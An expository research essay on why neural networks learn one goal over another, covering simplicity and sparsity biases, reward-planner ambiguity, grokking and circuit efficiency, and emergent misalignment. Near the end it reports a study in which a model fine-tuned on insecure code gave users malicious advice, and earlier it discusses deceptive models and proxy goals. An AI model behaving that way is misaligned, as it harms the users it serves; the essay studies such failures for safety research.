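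Any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity by choosing a code that gives likelier outcomes fewer bits. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes this point, and *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* similarly warns that "simplicity" can become just another word for likelihood. The claim that a network learns the simplest compatible goal is therefore a prediction only if someone chooses the language for measuring simplicity before seeing which goal the network learned.

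Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to what the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. Specifying *Hamlet* to someone who has never seen it takes the full text, but the title is enough for someone who has memorised the play. An untrained network's vantage point might contain common computing operations, and a pretrained network's might contain its weights.

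This brings the simplicity view much closer to the view that salience and history determine which goal a network learns, since both now imply that earlier training makes some goals easier to learn. It is still unclear whether anyone can calculate the lengths in advance. A good test would be to measure how many examples a pretrained network needs to learn each goal separately, as Marty and colleagues did for features in small networks, and use the result to predict which goal it learns when both fit the training data.

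Even a good measure of the space of possible goals would not show which goals training selects. The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives an example from biology. Perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but legs are common because evolution selected for them.

### A preference for few features

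*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) assumes that a learner receives the world already divided into features. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. It could learn the intended rule, or a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data, and a network can represent them about equally easily.

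This is a modern form of a riddle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Every emerald seen so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue afterwards. "Grue" seems more complicated only to people who grew up with "green" and "blue". In a culture whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, then green), "green" would need the longer definition.

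Aaronson and colleagues suggest preferring sparse rules, which depend on as few features as possible. "Emeralds are green" depends on the kind of stone, while "emeralds are grue" also depends on the date. Their main theorem concerns a correct rule $f$ and a learned rule $h$ that each depend on at most $k$ of $n$ features. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it requires about

$$m \approx \frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}$$

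training examples, where $d$ measures how flexible the rules are once the features are fixed. With high probability, every sparse $h$ that fits all these examples is then wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. The new inputs can differ from the old ones in any way at all, as long as the features that $f$ or $h$ uses keep the same joint distribution. Having more features to choose from costs little, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles $\log n$.

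Because of its condition on the features of $h$, the theorem does not rule out the wrong goal. In the mirrored version of CoinRun, the intended rule depends only on $c$, the coin's side, and the proxy depends only on $r$, the side where the level ends. Each uses one feature, so sparsity favours neither. When the experimenter moves the coin, $c$ and $r$ no longer always match. This changes their joint distribution, even if each still equals "left" half the time, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that learned $r$.

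Sparsity does exclude $(c+r)/2$, the candidate that the minimum-degree rule selects, because it uses both features. When the coin and the end of the level disagree, each trained network should follow one or the other if networks prefer sparse rules, but should output a value close to zero if they prefer low degree. Training many networks on the mirrored levels, with both inputs at the same scale, would test which prediction is right.

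A network's first layer can mix its inputs, so a feature may depend on several of them. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, provided that the class of rules is limited enough. They also trained a linear model on census data from Californians to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then tested it on Texans. Accuracy on Texans, averaged over the two income groups, peaked at 86.8% when the model used about 100 of 711 columns, and fell to 77.3% when it used about 700. Accuracy on new Californians was nearly the same in both cases.

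They describe this only as an association, and the sparsity came from an explicit penalty. The theorem gives a guarantee about sparse rules that fit, but doesn't cover which rule gradient descent finds. Showing that neural networks are biased toward sparse rules would still require separate evidence.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Even if we know an agent's behaviour completely and fix the language, we cannot use simplicity to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann studied how to infer what people want from what they do, but their argument applies to any agent. They divide the agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

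Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner always produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. One might hope to exclude such planners by preferring simple pairs. But three strange pairs are among the simplest, as a strong chess player illustrates:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the player |
|---|---|---|
| Makes these moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
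| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the player makes, 0 for others | Likes each move for its own sake |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the player makes, 0 for others | Dislikes each move and always picks the worst |

Anyone who has a compatible pair can run it to get the policy, so if the shortest description of the policy takes 10,000 bits, no compatible pair can take much less. Each of the three pairs adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it might take 10,050 bits.

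A sensible pair, which identifies what the player wants and which moves are mistakes, probably takes a longer description. For people, it would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use qualitative arguments to conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, but they prove that reversing the goal adds almost no complexity. Let $-p$ be the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then does what $p$ would do. The pair $(-p,-R)$ produces exactly the same behaviour as $(p,R)$, so describing the player as skilfully trying to win is about as simple as describing it as trying to lose and getting everything backwards.

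This is a problem for the view that networks learn the simplest compatible goal. A bias towards simple networks limits only the total complexity of 10,000 bits, which could all be in the planner or all in the goal. Ranking agents by the simplicity of their goals alone doesn't help, because a reward function that is zero everywhere always ranks first. The view needs an extra assumption about the planner. Hubinger makes one when comparing deceptive and honest models, by assuming that all the candidates have the same planning ability.

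All these pairs predict the same behavior, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent stays the same. It matters if later training improves the planner, because a player who wants to win should win more often when it plans better. Experimenters could look for evidence of an agent's goal by giving it more time to search and recording which outcomes become more common. This would not settle every detail of the goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that several reward functions usually fit a policy even under a given model of planning. It also examines how far a wrong model of planning can mislead attempts to infer the reward.

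### Counting weights and counting code

Even if researchers agreed on the planner, they would still have to decide whether to measure complexity by the length of a program or by the number of weights that a solution constrains. *Inductive biases stick around*, a post about why large networks generalise well, argues against measuring complexity by the network's total number of weights, because double descent suggests that larger networks can find simpler solutions.

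A commenter there distinguishes smoothness from description length. Penalising large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. If gradient descent favours smoothness, it may not be especially likely to find networks that search for good plans, even if such a search has a short description.

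Another commenter adds that a loop adds little to the length of a program but a lot to the size of an ordinary feedforward network, which uses each weight once per input. If one step of a search takes 1,000 weights, a hundred steps take 100,000. A program needs the code for the step only once, plus a counter of about 7 bits. Transformers reuse their weights at every position in a text, but in parallel, so this reuse does not let them feed the result of one step into the next, as it does in recurrent networks.

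Pope concludes from such considerations that one should count the constraints on a network's weights. He imagines an image generator that first draws a llama internally, then erases it and draws what the user requested. There are many possible llamas, so counting llamas suggests that most image generators work this way. But drawing and erasing a llama requires particular weights, whereas unused layers can have almost any weights, so networks with a hidden llama are rarer. Pope thinks networks that start from an unrelated goal and work out that they should do well in training are rarer for the same reason. Hubinger replied that working out how to do well is the hard part of the task, and that starting from a goal may be the simplest way to do it.

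Pope also expects networks to prefer short computations that run in parallel. A rough count shows why. In a network with 12 layers, where any layer can pass a signal on unchanged, a chain of ten steps can occupy the layers in $\binom{12}{10} = 66$ ways, while two independent chains of five steps can do so in $\binom{12}{5}^2 = 627{,}264$ ways. Both solutions have ten steps, but the parallel one has about 9,500 times as many arrangements, an advantage of 13 bits that program length does not reflect.

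Ebtekar and colleagues ask what could make a general-purpose learner work at all, and reach nearly the opposite emphasis. Suppose a learner is trying to identify a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set, and has seen that 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves. $19^{16}$ functions fit, and equally many of them give each possible answer for 0. The learner therefore needs a bias. Past success cannot justify the choice of bias, because finding out which bias works is also a learning problem. A bias toward low polynomial degree is reasonable here, but it fails badly on equally simple functions such as rounding down to a multiple of ten.

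Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the bias of modern models must come close to a universal one, because these models do well on very varied tasks. Their candidate for the universal bias is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that mixes the predictions of all programs, however long they take to run. It uses the same $2^{-L}$ weighting as Hubinger's count of programs. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains extra information about the data. Here too, programs can use everything in the learner's vantage point.

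The proof concerns an ideal that no computer can run, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether real networks favour all short programs. The evidence they cite includes the finding that wide networks with random weights disproportionately compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute, but a narrow network is only loosely like a short program. Pope's position is compatible with a weaker version of theirs, in which networks favour short programs among those that finish in a few steps. One could test which version holds by training networks with different numbers of layers on data that fit both a short program with many sequential steps and a longer program with few.

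A universal bias would not guarantee the intended goal either. If a proxy is ten bits shorter than the intended rule and fits the training data equally well, the ideal method gives the intended action a probability of only about 0.1% in the first situation where the two rules differ. The method corrects itself as soon as it receives the right answer, and its total error stays within the bound, but the correction may come too late for an agent that acts on its first prediction.

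### Goals apart from behaviour

All of this assumes that a network has a goal with a description length or a location in its weights. Belrose and Pope reject "goal realism", the idea that an AI has a real goal inside it that explains its behaviour. They think a network instead learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that people may find it useful to summarise those habits as a goal.

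One reason Belrose and Pope give is that a network with a separate "goal slot" would need extra machinery to pursue any goal someone puts there, including knowledge that is useless for its current task. They think training will usually favour a network specialised for the task. This is plausible for a maze agent with one reward, but less convincing for a system that has to do whatever its users ask, since such a system needs flexible machinery anyway.

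They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not be its goal. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose $N$ plans for an operation and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The result depends on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the classifier. If the model proposes a certain plan once in a billion attempts, a search through 1,000 proposals has about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. When $N$ is very large, they expect the system to choose plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but not elaborate schemes to avoid lawsuits. However, the hospital would only clean because the classifier scores that plan best, so the inner objective helps explain the failure.

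Their last example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no further fact to find, and that evolution only had to produce the right behaviour in the situations frogs were likely to meet. This may settle the question about the frog's mind, but a practical question remains, because a frog that snaps at all black dots behaves differently from one that snaps only at flies when a dot is not a fly. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

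Defenders of inner goals can argue by analogy with people. A person's goal of being in New York explains why they buy a ticket and predicts that they will look for another flight if the first is cancelled. A network's goal can explain its behaviour in the same way if the network represents an outcome and works backwards from it to its actions. The biases would then have to act on how the network represents outcomes. If the network has only habits, the biases act on its behaviour directly, and the experiments on functions are much more relevant.

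Several proposed measures of goal-directedness work on either view, because they use only behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what full use of its abilities would allow, so an agent that builds a poor tower because it measures badly can still score as fully goal-directed. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares a policy's probability under two sampling methods, one of which produces more goal-directed policies. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a goal by how well it predicts the agent's choices. For each achievable level of success, it takes the most random policy that reaches that level, and it uses whichever of these policies predicts the agent best. The levels include results worse than chance, so a goal and its exact opposite always get the same score, much as in Armstrong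 and Mindermann's reversed pair.

Researchers would have to intervene inside the network to find out whether it stores a goal separately from its skills. If they could change one component and the agent then pursued a different outcome in many unfamiliar situations, as competently as before, that would be strong evidence for a separate goal. If every such change also damaged the agent's skills, the agent would be better described as a set of habits.

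## What grokking shows about competing solutions

Researchers have already carried out this kind of intervention on a simpler choice than one between goals. When a network learns arithmetic from an incomplete table, it can memorise the entries it sees or learn a rule that also fills the gaps. Researchers have found a circuit that carries out the rule, and they can delete it, track its growth during training and compare its efficiency with that of memorising. If knowing the circuits lets researchers predict which solution survives, they should be able to do so here.

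### Addition on a circle

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers in *Grokking* on tables for operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers return to 0 after 96. In their best-known run, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little ability to fill in the other half until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to master it. They named this late jump grokking.

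Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Their main example was a one-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its circuit places every number on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. If the two numbers $a$ and $b$ sit at the angles $u$ and $v$, later layers combine them using the identities

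$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v,$$
$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u\,\cos v + \cos u\,\sin v,$$

which amounts to adding the angles. Finally, each candidate answer $c$ gets a score close to a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over a few frequencies. Every one of these cosines reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

A small case is easy to check by hand. Take $4+3$ modulo 5, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1 each number is 72° further round the circle than the last, so 4 sits at 288° and 3 at 216°. Their cosines are 0.309 and −0.809, and their sines are −0.951 and −0.588. The identities give

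$$(0.309)(-0.809) - (-0.951)(-0.588) = -0.809,$$
$$(-0.951)(-0.809) + (0.309)(-0.588) = 0.588.$$

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where 2 sits. At frequency 2 the steps are 144° and the calculation is the same. With equal weights, the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
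| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but a second makes its lead much larger. The second frequency matters more with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these from its output reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered its error on the test pairs.

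They applied the same deletions to earlier versions of the network. Up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit gradually replaced memorisation on the training pairs, while the error on new pairs hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only after that, as the memorised answers faded. The network therefore spent about 8,000 epochs changing from one solution to another with almost no sign of it in the test results, and the same could happen with goals.

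The measurements depended on knowing the finished circuit, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged having no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### None of the frequencies is low

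Spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first, doesn't directly apply to these frequencies, because the network receives every number as a separate symbol and all the symbols are equally far apart. For an untrained network, 57 is no closer to 58 than to 3, so a function of these symbols is neither smooth nor jagged.

The network has no basis for preferring low frequencies, because a wave's frequency depends on how the numbers are named. Suppose we rename each $n$ as $14n$ modulo 113. Addition still works, because $14a + 14b = 14(a+b)$, and training is unaffected, because the network never receives the names. But the wave that had frequency 14 now has frequency 1, the lowest possible, and the wave that had frequency 35 now has frequency 54, close to the maximum of 56. Since 113 is prime, some renaming turns any of the 56 frequencies into any other.

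Power and colleagues point out that renaming can even turn one operation into another. Without zero, multiplication modulo a prime $p$ is the same task as addition modulo $p-1$. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, used multiplication modulo 97 to test whether their addition results extended to a qualitatively different task. Their simpler networks generalised after about 24,800 steps, compared with 26,800 for addition. The similarity is reassuring about reliability but gives little evidence about other kinds of task, because the networks were in effect adding modulo 96.

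The frequencies that networks learn fit this argument. Nanda and colleagues repeated their main run with four other random seeds. One network used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the surviving frequencies in a two-layer network were spread almost evenly over all possible frequencies.

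He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the choice comes about. They trained a network with 512 hidden units on all the sums modulo 23. Each unit ended up with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. For a simplified version of the network, they prove that the frequencies compete inside each unit. The one that starts out largest, with the phases of its incoming and outgoing weights best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others and wins. One could therefore predict each unit's frequency from the random starting weights, but not from the task alone.

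This may also explain why two of Manir and Rupa's networks, which had different activation functions, both relied on frequencies 6 and 21. Manir and Rupa took the overlap as a sign of a common algorithm, but both runs used the same random seed, so the networks may have started with similar weights.

The form of the inputs can determine which of several otherwise equivalent frequencies a network learns first. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) encoded each number modulo 20 as a shifted copy of one pattern, made of waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first. That wave was also the slowest, so this run alone does not show whether strength or frequency mattered. But here too, renaming the numbers can turn the strongest wave into a fast one, so strength is the better explanation. Signal strength decided the outcome in the two-bit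 version of CoinRun in the same way.

The network gives the same sums whichever adequate set of frequencies it ends up using. But in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, a similarly arbitrary choice between the red and green colour grids changed which object an agent pursued.

### The cost of memorising

The frequencies are rival versions of the same rule. Whether the rule displaces memorisation is a different matter, and the best-supported theory of it comes from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, minimises

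$$\text{error} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lVert\theta\rVert$, the weight norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Even when a network gets every training example right, it can lower its error by becoming more confident, but that usually takes larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces a lot of confidence from small weights. When two circuits both fit the data, training can reduce the total by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other.

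A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. A circuit that adds correctly already handles any new example. Suppose that, to reach a certain level of confidence, the memorising circuit incurs a penalty of 1 unit per example, and the general circuit incurs 1,000 units for a dataset of any size. With 500 examples the memorising circuit has the lower penalty, and with 3,000 the general circuit does. The penalties are equal at 1,000 examples, the critical dataset size. The trade-off resembles the one in Marty and colleagues' compression theory, with the size of the weights in place of description length.

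The theory attributes the delay to the general circuit being slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation that mixed two ready-made circuits. The mixture grokked if the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. If both learned at the same speed, test error fell immediately. If the general circuit was less efficient, test error never fell.

They then trained real networks to add modulo 113 and measured how large the weights needed to be for a given confidence. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random answers, which follow no rule. To get networks that only used the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the runs in which more than 95% of the output came from the sines and cosines. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the weights needed by the rule-based networks did not depend on dataset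 size.

The theory also predicts that a network that has already grokked will lose the rule if training continues on a subset of the data below the critical size. Memorising then becomes the more efficient solution again, even though the subset contains nothing new and the rule still fits every example. Varma and colleagues observed this effect, which they call ungrokking. Test accuracy depended sharply on the size of the subset and fell almost to zero for small ones. The strength of weight decay did not affect the subset size at which this occurred, as the theory predicts. The pattern held for many other arithmetic tasks.

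Near the critical size, the theory allows a network to settle on a mixture of both circuits. Out of 200 runs, at least six clearly ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83%, and many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. These results are weaker evidence for the theory, because it would also have allowed networks to settle on just one circuit.

Ungrokking is impressive because the theory predicted it before anyone had reported it. The theory is less good at predicting individual runs, because efficiency varied so much between random seeds that the critical size differed from run to run. Nanda and colleagues also found a result that doesn't seem to fit the theory. Their networks failed to generalise when adding modulo 53 with the usual weight decay, but succeeded when it was five times as strong. If the strength of weight decay affects only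 speed, the failed networks may just have needed longer training, but we can't tell from runs that stopped without generalising.

Whether a network groks also depends on the kind of penalty. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of each weight, at three strengths, and no network grokked. They suspect that this penalty favours solutions that use few units, whereas the circle method uses many. If so, which solution has the smaller penalty depends on the training procedure as well as on the task.

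### Whether the size of the weights decides

The theory relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' million-step run had none. Varma and colleagues call this the theory's biggest limitation. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker preference, which would explain why grokking is usually slower without weight decay. Researchers have since disagreed about whether weight norm matters at all.

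*Omnigrok* (2022) proposed that solutions which merely fit the training data lie above a critical weight norm, so a network generalises once its weights have shrunk enough. Manir and Rupa found some support for this in five networks of equal width but different designs. The typical size of a weight at the moment of grokking averaged 0.0219, and two networks with different activation functions reached nearly the same value, although one took about seven times as long. But they ran each design only once, and the values ranged from 0.0160 to 0.0254, so the threshold is loose.

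Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report the opposite pattern in experiments with distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher had grokked arithmetic modulo 113, and the student had to learn arithmetic modulo 107 from 20% of the pairs. Without the teacher, the student did not generalise in 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. With the teacher, it generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights can be the main explanation of grokking.

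This shows that weights don't have to shrink for a network to generalise. It is weaker evidence about whether a network will memorise or generalise by itself, because the teacher had already found the rule. Without a teacher or weight decay, Singh and colleagues' networks failed to grok within 15,000 steps, even with 30% of the pairs. The students' success below the critical size doesn't refute circuit efficiency either, because that size applies to training on plain answers, and matching a teacher's probabilities as well is a different task.

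Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, got further by controlling the norm directly. They first let networks train freely and recorded the norm at which they grokked. For addition modulo 59 it was always close to 55, whether the network saw 30% or 65% of the pairs. They then trained new networks and, after memorisation, rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a fixed multiple of that value. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but at very different times:

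| Norm, relative to free training | 85% | 100% | 115% | 130% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median steps until grokking | 1,492 | 4,077 | 13,426 | 27,925 |

Up to a relative norm $\rho$ of about 125%, the time grew roughly as $e^{7.5\rho}$, so raising $\rho$ by 10 percentage points roughly doubled it. The same exponent fit the results for four moduli. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because they soon drifted back.

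This largely settles the dispute, at least for these networks. Larger weights delay generalisation, but there is no threshold that the weights must cross, so an experimenter who stops too early will mistake a delay for a failure. At 130%, no network had grokked by step 20,000, and Truong and colleagues had themselves earlier reported this as prevention. The law held for a transformer without layer normalisation, though with an exponent twice as large. With layer normalisation, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect.

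These results are consistent with the circuit efficiency explanation. Even if the total norm is fixed, a network can lower its error by moving weight from memorised answers to a circuit that produces more confidence from the same amount of weight. Truong and colleagues do not derive the exponent. Gradient starvation may partly explain the delay, since larger weights make the memorised answers more confident.

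### Two algorithms with the same answers

A network may have more than one general solution available to it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to a transformer lead it to add differently. The method that Nanda and colleagues discovered, which they call the Clock, has to multiply the sines and cosines of the two numbers, and attention can supply the multiplication. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it didn't depend on the input, the network instead averaged the two points that represent the numbers on a circle and worked out the sum from the direction of the midpoint. They call this method the Pizza, because it works inside the circle. It needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

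The Clock scores a candidate $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The Pizza's score has an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

On an ordinary clock face, $6+7$ and $10+3$ both give 1 o'clock, and at frequency 1 the Clock gives that answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for $6+7$ but only 0.26 for $10+3$, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. For $10+4$, the two numbers are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. In one network that added modulo 59, a single circle got 32.8% of the sums right, and three together got 91.4%.

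Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention a one-layer transformer kept. It usually learned the Pizza when it kept little attention and the Clock when it kept a lot, and the change between the two was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. All the networks in this comparison got every held-out sum right, so measuring accuracy could not have distinguished the two algorithms.

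Knowing which operations an architecture makes easy therefore helps to predict the algorithm, which supports the idea that simplicity depends on the parts a network has available. However, Zhong and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the two algorithms are not the only possibilities. By their strict criterion, only about a third of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. Nanda and colleagues had found some version of the Clock in every network that generalised with weight decay, so a researcher who had studied only those networks would have been too confident about what the next one would learn.

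### What carries over to goals

Memorising and adding disagree on unseen sums, even when those sums are of the same kind as the ones in training. Competing goals may agree on all such cases, as "get the coin" and "go right" do in CoinRun. Neither goal requires the network to store individual levels, so neither needs larger weights as the dataset grows, and there is no critical dataset size above which one starts to need smaller weights than the other. The theory then predicts only that weight decay favours whichever goal needs smaller weights. If that goal is "go right", training for longer strengthens the proxy.

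By the same reasoning, a late change in a network, like the one in grokking, need not be an improvement. In the arithmetic tasks, the efficient solution was also the intended one because the experimenters chose tasks with a compact rule. The theory does not guarantee that an efficient goal will also be the intended one.

The critical size reappears if the coin is somewhere else in a few levels. An agent that goes right can then earn full reward only by memorising what to do in those levels, and the more of them there are, the more it has to memorise. Beyond some number of exceptions, going for the coin is more efficient. This agrees with the compression theory, in which the number of distinguishing examples determines the outcome.

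Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits, each of which handles part of the task and none of which gets perfect accuracy alone. That would make efficiency harder to define and measure than in arithmetic. Their explanation also depends on there being no intermediates between memorising and general circuits, whereas goals can differ by degrees, as they did in Shah and colleagues' experiment with apples and shields.

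For a small agent, though, an experimenter could copy their method. One group of agents would train on levels where only the coin predicts the reward, and another on levels where the coin is invisible and always at the end. The experimenter could then compare how large each group's weights must be to produce equally confident actions, and use this to predict which goal an agent would learn from levels that fit both.

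Ungrokking suggests a further experiment. Agents could first learn to get the coin by training on levels where it can be anywhere, and then continue training, with weight decay, on levels where it is always at the end. The later levels never penalise going for the coin. But if "go right" needs smaller weights, the agents should still start ignoring the coin, and stronger weight decay should only make this happen sooner.

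## Whether the biases hold in pretrained language models

The maze agents and arithmetic networks all started from random weights. A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Before fine-tuning starts, the model already has features for sarcasm, honesty and many other things. As in the compression theory, these features can make otherwise complex rules easy to learn. A bias measured in untrained networks might therefore still hold after pretraining, but act on different features.

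### Sensitivity in transformers

The best-documented bias of transformers is their preference for functions of low sensitivity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* shows that choosing functions at random would not produce this bias. If a coin toss decides the output for each string of $N$ bits, a given string has sensitivity zero, meaning that flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged, with probability $2^{-N}$. There are $2^N$ strings, so on average one of them has sensitivity zero, and for large $N$ the chance that at least one does is about 63%. For a transformer with random weights, that chance is 100% once the inputs are long enough. In experiments, the bias persisted after training.

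*Trapped by simplicity* uses this bias to make a prediction, which a two-bit example illustrates. Suppose the correct label is 1 only if both bits are 1, and noise then flips each bit with 30% probability. A learner that sees two ones should still guess 0, because the chance that neither was flipped is only $0.7^2 = 49\%$. The rule "always 0" is wrong on 25% of the noisy examples, and the true rule on 25.5%. These error rates are nearly equal, so a learner that prefers low sensitivity should choose "always 0".

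They constructed a larger case in which a false rule predicted the noisy labels about as well as the true one but had much lower sensitivity. The transformers moved towards the false rule. LSTMs, which have less of the bias towards low sensitivity, also failed, but by memorising the training data. Here a bias named in advance clearly succeeded in predicting the transformers' behaviour. However, the networks were trained from scratch on bits, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to natural language.

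A single token such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a model must learn this to predict text well. Two prompts that differ by one token may therefore be far apart in the model's features, while two that share no words may be close. If a pretrained model prefers smooth functions, those functions are probably smooth in these features rather than in the tokens, which makes the bias harder to test.

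### Insecure code and malicious answers

The best-known evidence on how pretrained models generalise comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. When a user mentioned being bored, for example, it suggested looking for expired medicines to take. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

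On selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Another language model judged the answers.

In one control experiment, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Models trained on these answers did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent the answers imply matters, not just their content.

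The 6,000 examples fit both a narrow rule, "write flawed code when asked for code", and a broad one, "harm the user whatever the request". Let $c$ be $+1$ for a coding request and $-1$ for any other, and let the output be $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. Both are always $+1$ in training. The narrow rule is the function $c$, and the broad rule is the constant 1. The minimum-degree rule selects the constant, so it favours broad misalignment.

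This explanation came after the finding, which Betley and colleagues say surprised even researchers in the field. It also depends on choosing the right output bit. If the bit stood for "contains a security flaw", the same reasoning would predict flawed code in every answer, and the same result whether or not the user had asked for the flaws. Predicting malicious advice requires knowing that the model will treat the flaws as a sign of ill intent, a concept it can only have learned earlier. The rule also predicts harmful answers every time, but the model gave them 20% of the time.

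If the simplest rule is the one that changes the model's behaviour least, the narrow rule is simpler, because the original model already answers other questions harmlessly and only its code has to change. But the smallest change to the model's weights may not produce the narrow rule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues that found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. This resembles the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking, but the measurements were made after the phenomenon was known. To test whether they predict which rule a model learns, researchers would need to make them for a new pair of rules before anyone trains a model on data that fit both.

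Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. Among runs that fitted the training data equally well, none behaved substantially better than the others outside that data.

Weight decay, which drives much of grokking, seems to matter little here. Betley and colleagues found that removing it hardly changed the model's tendency to give misaligned answers, which levelled off after one pass through the data. A model that had only been pretrained also became misaligned, so the effect does not require safety training. However, this model answered everything in code, which made its answers harder to judge.

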